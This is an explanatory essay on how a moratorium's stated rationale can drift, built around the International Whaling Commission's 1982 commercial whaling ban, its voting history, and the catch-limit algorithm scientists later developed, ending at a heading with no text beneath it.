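# When a moratorium's original reason is met but the ban stays: the whaling case and AI halts

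## What rationale drift means, and how the whaling treaty works

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates the hunting of large whales, voted to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. One reason, according to an earlier version of its website, was that members had found it hard to agree on catch limits because the existing method relied on information that was too uncertain. The Commission's scientists then spent more than eight years developing a method that could handle poor data. The Commission accepted the method but has never used it. The suspension is still in force in October 2026, and some governments now defend it for reasons that no method of calculating catches could address. That month the British oceans minister, Stephen Morgan, called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in a statement from the Department for Environment,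 Food and Rural Affairs, *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*.

A moratorium suspends an activity for what its sponsors present as a temporary period, usually with a review date or a condition for ending it. The stated condition is whatever the text or its sponsors said must happen before the moratorium could end. Rationale drift occurs when a moratorium continues for reasons other than those that led to its adoption, after somebody has done the work that the stated condition called for. Doing that work may not be enough to meet the condition. In the whaling case, people agree that the scientists delivered something but disagree about whether it was enough.

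Even the word "moratorium" is disputed. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*, written when the International Court of Justice ruled on Japan's whaling in the Antarctic, Greenwood (2014) observed that many critics consider whaling intrinsically wrong and regard the measure as a complete ban with no end date, not as a true moratorium. Someone who has always understood it that way will not think its rationale has drifted.

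### A test for drift

Three questions help to decide whether a particular ban has drifted:

1. Was the condition met, and who says so?
2. Were the later reasons absent at adoption?
3. Would the ban fall without them?

A "yes" to all of them makes a clear case. Real cases seldom give such clean answers, and each question has its own difficulty.

People often disagree about whether a moratorium's condition has been met, because the condition tends to require something of experts while politicians hold the power to end the ban. The whaling scientists could report that their method was ready, but only the governments could change the rules. If the governments then do nothing, supporters of the ban can argue that the condition is still unmet, and opponents can argue that the governments are refusing to recognise that it has been met. Vague conditions make this worse. According to the Commission,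 the 1982 wording "implied" that better scientific knowledge might one day make it possible to set catch limits above zero for some stocks, but the wording does not specify how much better the knowledge has to be.

Checking whether the later reasons were absent at adoption requires looking beyond the text of the ban. Drafters write down the reason that will win enough votes, and may leave other reasons for speeches, explanations of vote and campaign leaflets. A reason that first appears in official documents ten years later may have been widely discussed informally at the time of the vote.

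It is even harder to tell whether the ban would fall without the newer reasons, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Governments sometimes add reasons to a ban that the original reason would have sustained by itself, so the added reasons aren't what keeps it in place. The ban may also last mainly because the voting rules protect whatever is already in force. But those rules are never quite the whole explanation, because some governments still have to cast the votes that stop repeal, and their reasons for doing so matter.

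Several things can be mistaken for rationale drift. As an example of actual drift, suppose a county closes a lake to fishing until biologists have counted the trout. They finish the count and find plenty, but the county keeps the lake closed because anglers disturb the nesting herons, a reason nobody had raised before.

Now suppose the order had called for both a count and a warden to check what anglers took home, and the county never hired the warden. The condition is then only partly met, and the closure still rests on its original terms. Defenders of the whaling ban make a similar argument. The Commission agreed that an inspection and observation scheme must be in place before commercial whaling resumed, and by 2006 its talks on such a scheme had reached an impasse. The whaling case is less clear, though, because one can dispute whether inspection was part of the 1982 condition or governments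 added it later. A requirement added after adoption can be an honest clarification or a form of drift, depending on whether the people who added it would have lifted the ban once it was met.

Suppose instead that the count comes back high, and the next summer a parasite starts killing the trout. The county keeps the lake closed because of this new evidence, but the harm it fears is the same as before, the loss of the fish. A regulator who ignored the evidence would be doing the job badly, which critics tend to miss when they call every new argument a moving of the goalposts.

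Finally, suppose that several councillors had said from the outset that they wanted a lake without anglers, and that the order mentioned only trout because trout brought in the last few votes. If those councillors vote to keep the lake closed after the count is done, they are acting on a reason they held from the start but left out of the order. A colleague who voted for the closure only because of the trout may feel cheated, and with better cause than under true drift, where nobody misled anyone at the beginning. Much of this applies to the whaling moratorium. The Commission's account of the 1982 decision lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" as a factor, alongside scientific uncertainty. So at least some of today's moral objection already existed when the governments voted, and the whaling record has to be checked for how much of it did and who held it.

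### The 1946 convention and its rules

Governments adopted the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington on 2 December 1946. Two earlier treaties had tried to restrain whaling, mostly for the industry's own sake. According to *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment, the parties to the 1937 agreement wanted "to secure the prosperity of the whaling industry". The 1946 convention has two aims. In its preamble, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), the governments recognised that whalers had over-fished one area and one species after another, and undertook to conserve the stocks and "thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry".

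Each side in the whaling dispute relies on one half of that sentence. Before the Court, Australia argued that the treaty had evolved into an agreement about conservation. Japan replied that conservation was only ever a means of keeping the industry going. Greenwood found neither reading wholly persuasive, since the preamble contains both purposes. The Court as a whole took a similar view. It added that the Commission's decisions may stress one of the two objectives but cannot alter the treaty's object and purpose, a limit that matters for any account of drift. A government that opposes all whaling on principle is therefore working within a treaty whose founders expected whaling to continue. That gives it some incentive to argue in terms of stocks, uncertainty and enforcement, whatever its deeper reasons are. It also makes it harder to tell from official papers when those deeper reasons took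 hold.

The convention set up the Commission, in which every member government has one vote. The Commission had 89 member states in October 2026, according to the German newspaper taz in *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*, though only about 60 sent delegates to that month's meeting in Hobart. Many members have no whalers.

In 1950 the Commission created a Scientific Committee to advise it. The Committee has up to 200 members, many of them nominated by governments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). It analyses data on whale stocks and supplies the findings on which the Commission is supposed to act. The Commission can decline to adopt a method even if the Committee recommends it unanimously, and the Committee's chair resigned over such a case in 1993.

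The rules that bind whalers are in the Schedule, an annex that counts as part of the convention. The treaty's articles contain few whaling rules themselves, but they let the International Whaling Commission amend the Schedule to specify protected species, seasons, closed waters, size limits, gear and the maximum catch. A 1956 protocol, which the Commission prints with its *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), added methods of inspection to that list, so the Schedule could cover inspection a quarter of a century before the moratorium.

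An amendment to the Schedule needs three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions or absent members. In 2024 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic won 40 votes to 14 with three abstentions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024), and failed because 40 out of 54 is 74 per cent. Paragraph 10(e), the 1982 clause that set commercial catch limits at zero, entered the Schedule by a three-quarters vote and can be removed only by another, so a minority of just over a quarter is enough to keep it. According to the essay *Almost Saving Whales* (2012), with members split into two camps, "the status quo wins by default" whenever anyone reopens the matter.

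Under Article V, the Commission's amendments to the Schedule must be necessary to carry out the aims of the convention, provide for the "conservation, development, and optimum utilization" of whales, and take account of the interests of the whaling industry and of the people who buy its products. They must also "be based on scientific findings", and much of the argument about the moratorium has been over this requirement. Japan told the Court that the ban came from fundamental opposition to whaling and had no basis in scientific assessment. A defender of the ban can answer that uncertainty is itself a finding, and that a catch limit of zero is a reasonable response to it.

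Article V's requirement that amendments rest on scientific findings has two gaps. The first is that it does not cover leaving an old amendment in place. If the science that justified a rule changes, the Commission does not have to revisit the rule. It only needs scientific grounds for any replacement. The requirement, which whaling nations cite against the moratorium, therefore applies far more directly to the 1982 decision than to any later decision to do nothing. The second gap is that none of the convention's eleven articles makes anyone responsible for judging whether an amendment rests on scientific findings. The Court did not take up that question for the moratorium either. Greenwood thought the moratorium's scientific basis could not affect the case, which was about Japan's research permits, and he pointed out that Japan had in any event accepted the ban.

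Japan had at first refused it, as the convention allows. After the Commission notifies governments of an amendment, each has ninety days to object. If one does, the amendment is delayed for everyone by another ninety days so that others can decide whether to object too. It then binds every government that has not objected, and an objector is exempt until it withdraws its objection. *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, in the International Environmental Agreements Database, lists four objections to paragraph 10(e), from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. For all other members the clause took effect on 3 February 1983. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan withdrew its own in stages that took effect in 1987 and 1988, by its own account under American pressure. Norway and Russia never did. The procedure is still in use. When the International Whaling Commission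 circulated its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (2014), governments had until 4 January 2015 to respond, and the Czech Republic objected.

Besides objecting, governments have two other ways out of the moratorium. Article VIII lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, outside all the rules of the Schedule. Japan began a research hunt in the Antarctic in the season after it gave up its objection, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014). The Court ruled in 2014 that the hunt's second phase did not qualify for this exemption. A government can also leave the convention by giving notice before 1 January for the following 30 June, and Japan left in 2019. These options make the central question less pressing. A whaling state that can hunt under an objection has less need to prove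 that the scientists met the condition, and *Almost Saving Whales* describes the whaling states as fairly content with the status quo. Their opponents, meanwhile, can keep the zero catch limit in the Schedule without having to confront every whaling fleet.

The Commission can also pass resolutions. Article VI lets it make recommendations on anything to do with whales or whaling, by a simple majority, but these do not bind anybody. The Court accepted that resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimously may help in interpreting the treaty, and Australia cited 40 resolutions to argue that the treaty had turned towards conservation. Greenwood found that ten of them had passed by consensus, the last in 1994. The other 30 had gone to a vote, and some passed narrowly, including one by 24 to 20 in 2003 and one by 30 to 27 in 2005. He thought the resolutions showed that the parties disagreed, and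 that giving them the force of amendments would bring in "through the back door" changes that could not win three quarters of the votes.

In 2018 Japan proposed a package that combined a Schedule amendment with a resolution. Because the two parts needed different majorities, Japan also proposed that the resolution should stand only if the amendment passed. The package lost by 27 votes to 41 with two abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, so it would have failed under either rule. More relevant to drift, a narrow majority can use resolutions alone to put new reasons for opposing whaling on the record, year after year, without reopening the clause that keeps the catch at zero.

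## 1972 to 1982: the reasons given for stopping commercial whaling

The campaign for a moratorium started outside the Commission. In June 1972, at the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm, the United States proposed that governments stop commercial whaling for ten years. Robert White, who presented the proposal, argued that a pause would give stocks time to start rebuilding, scientists time to gather the knowledge needed for long-term management, and governments time to strengthen the Commission. Japan offered to accept a pause only for endangered or depleted stocks. White refused because the Commission already protected the five species that everyone agreed were endangered, so the Japanese version would have changed nothing. The conference approved the ten-year moratorium by 53 votes to none, with Brazil, Japan and Spain abstaining.

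Much of the detailed writing on this period comes from the whaling side. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi, 1989) gives a year-by-year account that includes the Stockholm debate. Sumi was a Japanese professor of international law who doubted that the ban was rational. Morishita collected delegates' statements in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013) while working at a Japanese fisheries institute. Goodman, who wrote *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (2017), has sat in Japan's delegation since 1998. All three draw on the Commission's records, so their quotations are probably accurate, but they chose which ones to print. The best check on them is the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), the record of an American congressional hearing, which includes a day-by-day report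 by staff who welcomed the ban.

### Ten years of votes

Days after Stockholm, the United States asked the Commission to set all its catch limits to zero. Its delegation argued that so little was known about the stocks that suspending whaling was "only common prudence". The Scientific Committee disagreed because it thought a blanket moratorium, like the "blue whale unit", made the mistake of treating many stocks as one. The Commission had until then counted Antarctic catches in these units, with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales, which encouraged whalers to deplete the largest species. The Committee wanted separate limits for each stock and a decade of intensified research. In 1973 it repeated that there was no biological need for a general ban. In 1974 it added that whale species might compete with one another, so sparing all of them might not be the quickest way to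 rebuild the most depleted.

Goodman counts 29 moratorium proposals between 1972 and 1982, of which the Commission adopted one. The table gives the votes on a general moratorium for the years with a recorded count.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 1973 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 62% |
| 1980 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 59% |
| 1981 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 67% |
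| 1982 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% |

The 1972 figures are the ones John Byrne, the American commissioner, gave Congress. Sumi reports seven votes against and three abstentions, for a vote at the committee stage. By either count, supporters gained a simple majority within a year but took another nine years to reach three quarters.

The moratorium passed in 1982 mainly because new members had joined the Commission. Membership grew from 14 in 1972 to 39 in 1982, with 18 countries joining between 1980 and 1982. According to the staff of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, the vast majority of the newcomers sympathised with the conservationist side. Sumi complains that campaigners had brought in countries with no interest in whaling, such as Monaco and St Lucia. At the 1982 meeting, Japan's commissioner pointed out that the Scientific Committee's report still did not recommend a general ban, and Goodman,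 citing earlier work he wrote with Morishita, agrees.

From 1972 to 1974, the United States proposed a ten-year moratorium. When it took the matter up again in 1979, it asked for an indefinite one.

### Why the old procedure could not produce agreed limits

The Commission answered the first round of proposals with a compromise, the New Management Procedure of 1974. It borrowed from fisheries science the idea that a population reduced somewhat below its natural size breeds faster and so yields a larger surplus for hunters. Scientists were to compare each stock with the size at which that surplus peaks. Whalers could hunt a stock well above that size down towards it, take only the surplus from a stock near it, and take nothing from a stock below it. The United States voted for the procedure as a step forward, though it still wanted the ten-year moratorium.

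To classify a stock, scientists had to know roughly how many whales it contained and how many there had been before whaling. They could not count the whales, so they inferred the numbers from catches. Van Drimmelen (1991), in *The International Mismanagement of Whaling*, explains why this method went wrong. The main indicator was the number of whales killed per day of hunting, which should drop as whales become scarce. But faster ships and better harpoons kept the daily catch high, and fleets that had emptied one area moved to a fresh one, where the daily catch rose again. The proportion of females in the catch might have given a warning, but whalers seldom recorded sex. A whale's age can be read from layers in its ear plug, but crews in a hurry had no time to extract it.

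By 1982 the Scientific Committee could not settle on a single catch limit for several stocks. For fin whales off East Greenland and Iceland it offered three possible limits of 118, 167 and 225. Its majority concluded that scientists had overestimated Peru's stock of Bryde's whales by two to six times and advised a limit of zero, while a minority advised 340. For sperm whales in the western North Pacific it could recommend no number at all, and the Seychelles complained that other scientists had not been able to check the Japanese data behind one set of estimates. Argentina's delegate said governments would have to vote on that stock on purely political grounds. Even the plentiful minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere did not fit the classification well. In 1979 the Committee had found that their numbers were growing because other whales had dwindled, which the classification did not allow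 for. In 1984 the best estimate of Antarctic minkes fell from just over 400,000 to about 250,000, according to van Drimmelen, only because scientists had changed their methods and assumptions.

None of this settled whether all whaling should stop. Canada argued in 1980 that the procedure already provided selective moratoria, because it set a zero limit wherever a stock was in trouble. An observer from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization told the 1982 meeting that current catches were generally sustainable, but he warned that some countries were withholding data, which made it harder for the scientists to give advice. Byrne himself told Congress that the Commission had cut catch limits by about 73 per cent in a decade. Supporters of a ban could answer that the same decade had exposed repeated serious overestimates.

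### What the delegations said they wanted

Most supporters cited scientific uncertainty. In 1974 the American commissioner based his request on falling catch rates for fin whales and on the Food and Agriculture Organization's finding of "gross uncertainties in the data". In 1979 Sweden's delegate cited "too many gaps in the science" and offered to discuss reopening whaling once there were scientific results.

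By 1979 the United States had a longer list of reasons for a moratorium. Its commissioner, Richard Frank, told that year's meeting that the procedure could not cope with serious declines, that members were failing to submit data and to fund the Commission, and that trade with whalers outside the treaty undermined the rules. He wanted a moratorium "until responsible management is possible". Better mathematics would have solved only some of these problems. At least one leading sponsor had linked the end of the ban to whalers' conduct as well as to whale numbers, which matters for the later dispute over inspection.

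Britain added a condition about how whales were killed. In 1979 its delegation asked for a moratorium so that scientists could make a thorough assessment, and said governments should consider resuming whaling only if stocks recovered and if "improvement in methods of killing" justified it. In 1981 it repeated both points and said that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Britain was therefore already concerned before the moratorium about the cruelty that a British minister condemned in October 2026. But in 1981 its delegation treated cruelty as a fault that whalers could correct.

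Other governments shared the concern, and the Commission already had rules about it. In 1980 it banned the cold harpoon, which carries no explosive, for all commercially hunted species except minkes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1981) extended the ban to minkes from the 1982/83 season. Japan, Norway, Iceland, Brazil and the Soviet Union objected.

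Australia went much further. It had once been a whaling country, but in 1979 it announced that it would oppose whaling at home and abroad. Its declaration, which D'Amato and Chopra (1991), in *Whales*, quote, described the harpooning of whales as "offensive to many people" who regard them as "special and intelligent animals". The Australian commissioner gave five reasons for the change:

- whales might be highly intelligent;
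- more and more Australians thought whaling immoral;
- substitutes for whale products would soon be available;
- whalers killed the animals inhumanely;
- some species might not survive.

A reliable method of setting catches could resolve only the last of these. D'Amato and Chopra, who argue that whales have an emerging legal right to life, add that New Zealand and the Seychelles took similar positions at the same meeting. Three years later the Seychelles proposed the ban that the Commission adopted, and Australia was the first to second it. These governments' reasons for opposing whaling included a moral objection from the start.

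### How the 1982 text took shape

Five governments brought proposals to the July 1982 meeting in Brighton, under an agenda item called "Ending of Commercial Whaling". The Seychelles called its proposal "A Negotiated End to Commercial Whaling". Supporters of a ban united behind it because it delayed the stop by three years, which made three quarters of the votes look attainable.

It also set a catch limit of zero on every stock instead of declaring a moratorium. Staff of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs explained that this was an advantage because whalers who wanted to resume would carry the burden of proof and need a three-quarters vote for each stock. The Netherlands proposed an amendment to end the stop after ten years, then withdrew it.

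The sentence promising a review came late in the week. By then West Germany, Oman, South Africa and Switzerland had said they could not support the proposal because it might conflict with Article V's requirement for scientific findings. The staff report does not identify who asked for the new sentence, but a promise of review based on scientific advice partly met that objection. West Germany and Oman voted yes, and the other two abstained.

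Supporters also gave way on catches in the meantime, agreeing to abstain while the whaling countries raised the 1983 limits to about 6,000 whales more than the Technical Committee, the Commission's preparatory body, had recommended. The amendment then passed by 25 votes to 7. The staff called the margin comfortable, but if one supporter had voted no, the share would have been exactly the 75 per cent required, and if two had, the amendment would have failed.

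### Paragraph 10(e), clause by clause

The International Whaling Commission sent the amendments to governments on 6 August 1982, in a circular cited here as *Amendments to the Schedule* (1982). Paragraph 10(e) has two sentences.

The moratorium clause begins "Notwithstanding the other provisions of paragraph 10", the paragraph that contains the New Management Procedure. The Commission left the old classification in the Schedule but overrode the catches it would have allowed. Catch limits for "all stocks" become zero from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, "and thereafter". This includes the southern minkes, which the Seychelles' delegate had said earlier that week were in no danger of extinction. The zero limit covers only killing "for commercial purposes", so it does not apply to hunting by indigenous peoples such as the Inuit of Alaska. Sumi objects that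 the clause exempted hunters of the bowhead, a truly endangered whale, while protecting the minke. That difference needs explaining if the clause was meant purely to protect stocks.

The second sentence obliges the Commission to keep the provision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest it must make a "comprehensive assessment" of how the decision has affected whale stocks, and must consider changing the clause and setting different catch limits. Read literally, the assessment concerns what the pause did for the whales, not how many there were or whether anybody could calculate a safe catch. A few seasons could show little, since estimates from the early 1970s, cited by D'Amato and Chopra, were that fin whales would need fifteen years to recover under a total ban and blue whales fifty.

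The clause requires the Commission to consider catch limits other than zero, but Morishita goes beyond the wording when he reads it as requiring such limits. It has no end date and stays in force without renewal, although Sumi calls it a five-year moratorium, as do D'Amato and Chopra, who take the opposite side. It contains no test, such as a number of whales, a level of recovery or a degree of scientific confidence, that would oblige the Commission to lift the ban. It also does not mention cruelty, intelligence, the morality of killing whales, inspection or the design of a new procedure.

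### A pause or a ban

Morishita argues that the Commission adopted an ordinary temporary measure of the sort fisheries managers use when they lack data. Statements from 1982 support him well. Spain's delegate called the proposal "just a temporary interruption of the activity". St Lucia's delegate insisted that it was a proposal on catch limits and not a total ban, and the Seychelles' delegate described it as "not a ban or a moratorium". The House Committee on Foreign Affairs staff, who had no reason to help Japan, recorded the Spanish and St Lucian remarks in much the same terms. Byrne also argued from a lack of knowledge, telling Congress that existing data and management practices were "totally inadequate" for managing whales without unacceptable risk.

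However, the remarks about catch limits are weaker evidence than they look. Supporters had preferred zero limits to a declared moratorium because zero limits would be harder to reverse. A delegate who denied proposing a moratorium may have been reassuring the whalers or accurately describing the proposal's legal form.

The proposal's title is the first evidence for the other reading, that the moratorium was a ban expressed in temporary language. The Seychelles' delegate also described the Commission as a growing alliance committed to "preserving all cetaceans for posterity", and Antigua's told the final debate that "the humane aspect is the overriding concern". Don Bonker, who chaired the congressional hearing, said the decision would in effect "bring an end to all commercial whaling", which he called a long-sought goal of the United States. Morishita's list of statements omits Antigua's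 statement and the one Australia made in 1979. He does qualify his claim that the proposal was discussed as a normal conservation measure with "at least on the surface", and Goodman makes the same reservation.

Of the 25 governments that voted yes, some wanted whaling to end for good and others, including Spain, said they were voting for a pause. The House staff thought that scientific uncertainty had helped to persuade uncommitted non-whaling states to "err on the side of caution". The amendment passed with a margin of one vote, so it needed the votes of some of those states. Uncertainty was therefore a reason for the moratorium's adoption, even if it was not what mattered most to Australia. The suspicion that scientific arguments merely hid moral ones does not fit Australia well, because it had announced its moral objection three years earlier. The agreed wording suited both groups because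 it committed the Commission to reconsider the moratorium by 1990 and left the result open.

At the meeting, Norway's commissioner, who believed that whaling could continue under better rules, proposed revising the New Management Procedure instead of imposing a ban. The Technical Committee set up a working group to discuss the proposal, but the Commission adopted the ban. According to Goodman, the Commission asked its scientists for a new way of setting catch limits only after that decision, and this request led to the Revised Management Procedure.

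## 1982 to 1992: the catch-limit procedure that scientists built

Although paragraph 10(e) did not call for a new method of setting catch limits, the Scientific Committee spent most of the next decade building one. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002), the Committee began with the Comprehensive Assessment, a major review of the stocks' present numbers, recent trends and productivity, meaning how fast a stock can replace the whales it loses. From the outset the Committee thought it also needed new objectives and procedures, because the old ones had failed and because it recognised the limits of the data it had and was likely to get. According to Goodman, the Commission asked for a method that was both safe and practical.

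The procedure therefore addressed scientific uncertainty, the reason many delegations had given for voting yes, more closely than it addressed the wording they had voted for. In 1992, an opponent of whaling could say that the moratorium's text did not commit the Commission to ending the ban once such a procedure existed. A whaler could reply that the text required the Commission to consider other catch limits, which it could hardly do without a method of calculating them.

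The method covers only baleen whales, which filter their food from the water and include the blue, fin, sei and minke. The moratorium also covers sperm whales, for which the Committee had been unable to recommend any catch limit in 1982.

### Three aims and several candidates

*Whither Whaling?* (Gambell 1992), an editorial by the Commission's secretary, summarised the Committee's three aims shortly before that summer's meeting. Catch limits should be stable from year to year, so that the industry could plan. Whaling should not deplete a stock below some chosen level. Subject to that, whalers should get the highest catch that could continue indefinitely. These aims conflict, because a limit that responds quickly to evidence of decline protects the whales but is unstable, and a very low limit is safe but gives up most of the possible catch.

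Several scientists proposed procedures, and the Committee compared them by testing each on computer-simulated whale stocks. In 1991 it chose Justin Cooke's.

Butterworth, a fisheries scientist at the University of Cape Town, contrasts this way of giving scientific advice with the traditional approach, in which scientists agree on a "best" assessment of a stock and then work out a catch from it. Under the new approach, they first agree on which data to use and on a rule that turns the data into a catch limit, then test the rule before anyone hunts by it. Butterworth credits the Commission with pioneering the method, which fisheries managers elsewhere have slowly taken up. It suited a committee that had offered three different limits for one stock of fin whales in 1982, because scientists who disagreed about the number of whales could still agree on a rule that worked tolerably well whichever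 of them was right.

Gambell wrote that the 1990 deadline in paragraph 10(e) "has come and gone" with the catch-limit procedure still unfinished. By then the Committee had also revised its view of the most important stock, Antarctic minkes. The best estimate in 1984 had been about 250,000, and Gambell put the number at 750,000. He thought that Antarctic and North Atlantic minkes should be able to sustain modest catches.

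### How the procedure calculates a limit

The core of the Revised Management Procedure (RMP) is a calculation called the Catch Limit Algorithm. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme*, which governments adopted in 1994, identifies the final specification as Annex H in volume 44 of the Commission's reports. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) sets out the same calculation in the annex's notation. Huseby and Aldrin wrote the program at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo.

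The algorithm needs the number of whales killed in each year since whaling on the stock began, and a series of estimates of the stock's size, each with a measure of its uncertainty. The estimates come from surveys in which observers on ships count the whales they see. The algorithm does not use the age and sex of the catch, or the number of whales killed per day of hunting, which had misled the Committee in the 1970s.

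The algorithm then uses a simple model to reconstruct the stock's history:

P(next year) = P − C + 1.4184 × µ × P × (1 − (P ÷ P₀)²)

Here P is the number of whales at the start of a year, C is that year's catch, and P₀ is the number before whaling. The last term is natural growth, which falls to zero when the stock is back at its original size, because the sea can feed no more whales. The productivity µ sets how fast a small stock grows. The algorithm uses values of µ from 0 to 0.05, which correspond to growth of 0 to about 7 per cent a year in a very small stock.

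Nobody knows µ, or how far whaling has reduced the stock. The surveys may also be biased, because observers may miss whales that are under water or count some twice. The algorithm therefore starts by treating a wide range of possibilities as equally likely. The stock may be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent of its original size, and the surveys may find anything from almost none of the whales to two thirds more than there are. The algorithm then raises the probability of the combinations that fit the survey results and lowers that of the rest.

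The algorithm uses Bayesian inference, but deliberately multiplies the variance of each survey estimate by 16, which makes the standard error four times as large. A survey accurate to within about 20 per cent counts roughly as if it were accurate to within 80. This prevents one misleading survey from moving the catch limit far, but it also limits the effect of a good survey.

For each combination of possibilities, the algorithm works out what the catch should be if that combination were true. Write D for the stock's present size as a share of its original size, so that D = P ÷ P₀. The catch is then:

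L = 0, if D is 0.54 or less

L = 3 × µ × (D − 0.54) × P, if D is more than 0.54

The procedure sets a catch limit of zero for any stock below 54 per cent of its pre-whaling level. Above that level, the share of the stock that whalers may take rises steadily with the stock's size and productivity.

Because the algorithm does this for every combination, it produces a range of possible catches, each with a probability. The limit is the 41st percentile of that range (Huseby and Aldrin give the usual setting as 0.4102). Because this is below the median, poorer information generally leads to a lower limit. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, warn that a setting above 0.5, such as the 0.5222 Norway was using at the time, could have the opposite effect and reward whalers for uncertain surveys.

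Under the 41 per cent rule, the catch limit is zero for any stock that nobody has counted. Before any survey, the algorithm treats every level of depletion as equally likely, so the chance that a stock is at or below the cut-off is 54 per cent. Whalers can hunt only after surveys have brought that chance below 41 per cent. This puts the burden of proof on whalers, as the supporters of the 1982 amendment wanted.

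### Where a hunted stock would settle

In the model, a stock adds the most whales each year when it stands at about 58 per cent of its original size. A manager who wanted the largest possible catch would hold it there and take all the growth, much as the New Management Procedure of 1974 had tried to do. With perfect information, the RMP would allow a catch of only about 12 per cent of that growth, so the stock would keep increasing until the permitted catch matched its growth. The two formulas are equal at about 75 per cent of the original size, whatever the value of µ. Under the same cut-off, any fishery that had reduced its fish to half their original number would have to close.

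The Committee could adjust how cautious the algorithm was by changing the percentile. It simulated a nearly untouched stock of low productivity and adjusted the percentile until the median result after 100 years of whaling was 60, 66 or 72 per cent of the stock's original size. Aldrin and colleagues later ran this simulation for 300 years and found that 100 years had been too short for such slow-breeding animals to reach their long-run level. The versions set to reach 60, 66 and 72 per cent ended at 73, 74 and 76 per cent.

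The full procedure adds safeguards around the algorithm. It reduces the limits if surveys lapse, so that whalers cannot hunt for decades based on an old count. It also accounts for different breeding stocks sharing a feeding ground, which the algorithm does not. If whalers took the whole limit from one convenient bay, they might wipe out a small local stock while the total for the ocean looked healthy. Hammond and Donovan (2003), in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, explain that the procedure therefore sets limits for "Small Areas". Each should contain a single stock, or stocks so well mixed that whalers can only take from them in proportion to their numbers. Scientists must draw more Small Areas when they know less about which whales belong to the same stock.

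### Two invented stocks

Suppose that two stocks each had 20,000 whales before whaling, and that scientists somehow know everything about them, including that µ is 0.02.

| | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Whales now | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of original size (D) | 40% | 80% |
| Natural growth this year | 191 | 163 |
| Catch limit | 0 | 250 |

Stock A is below the cut-off, so its catch limit is zero even though the stock is growing by 191 whales a year. If nobody hunts it, it will take about fourteen years to reach 54 per cent, after which the rule will allow a small catch. For Stock B the limit is 3 × 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.54) × 16,000, or 250 whales a year. That is more than the stock's annual growth, so Stock B will shrink. As it shrinks, the limit falls and the growth rises, until at just under 15,000 whales both are about 187 a year.

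Now suppose, more realistically, that scientists are unsure about Stock B. Ten versions of its history fit the evidence equally well, and the rule gives a catch for each: 0, 0, 0, 40, 90, 150, 250, 400, 600 and 900. The average is 243, but the limit is the value 41 per cent of the way up the list, which is 90. If five of the ten versions had put the stock below the cut-off, the limit would have been zero, however large the other five catches were.

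The results for real whales are of a similar size. When Japan was about to resume commercial whaling in 2019, its RMP Team applied the algorithm to an estimated 34,718 sei whales. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* gives the resulting limit as 174, or half of one per cent of the stock, even with the least cautious of the three settings.

### What the simulations tested

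The Committee relied on simulation because testing the procedure on living whales would have taken a century. The programmers wrote a more detailed model of a whale stock, with ages and sexes, fixed its true size and productivity, and gave it thirty years of past hunting. They then generated a survey with random errors and passed only the survey and the recorded catches to the algorithm. The algorithm set a limit, the simulated whalers took that many whales, and the stock bred. This cycle repeated for 100 simulated years, usually with a new survey every five. Because the survey errors were random, the programmers ran each trial many times and looked at the worst outcomes as well as the typical ones.

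Most trials began with the stock at 99, 60 or 30 per cent of its original size and a maximum sustainable catch of either 1 or 4 per cent of the stock a year. The Committee then added errors and disasters to the trials, and Aldrin and colleagues list the main ones.

| What goes wrong | How the trial represents it |
|---|---|
| False catch records | Whalers reported half of their true past catch |
| Biased surveys | Every survey is 50 per cent too low, or 50 per cent too high |
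| Sudden disasters | Half the stock dies, at random, once every fifty years on average |
| Long-term environmental change | The number of whales the sea can support doubles or halves over a century |
| Changing productivity | The breeding rate steps up or down every 33 years |
| Missing surveys | Surveys take place only every ten years, or stop before management begins |
| Severe past overhunting | The stock starts at 5 per cent of its original size |

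In 2006 Aldrin and colleagues reran most of these trials with five versions of the algorithm, three with settings from the 1990s and two with new, less cautious settings. All five performed satisfactorily on the basic trials, even when the stock bred more slowly than the scientists thought plausible. The least cautious version, designed to let stocks settle at 66 per cent, carried too high a risk of severe depletion in six trials, and in three of those the surveys had overcounted the whales by half. The Norwegian fisheries ministry paid for part of this work and had an interest in larger catches, which makes the finding against the least cautious version more credible. The results also show that the procedure's safety depends on the setting governments choose, and that overcounting is among the errors it handles least well.

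The United States arranged its own independent scientific peer review of the algorithm. NOAA's *Whaling* (1994), a notice from the American ocean agency, announced the review's report in January 1994. The Scientific Committee, judging its own work, later agreed that it had adequately addressed the concerns that followed from the review.

### What they left out

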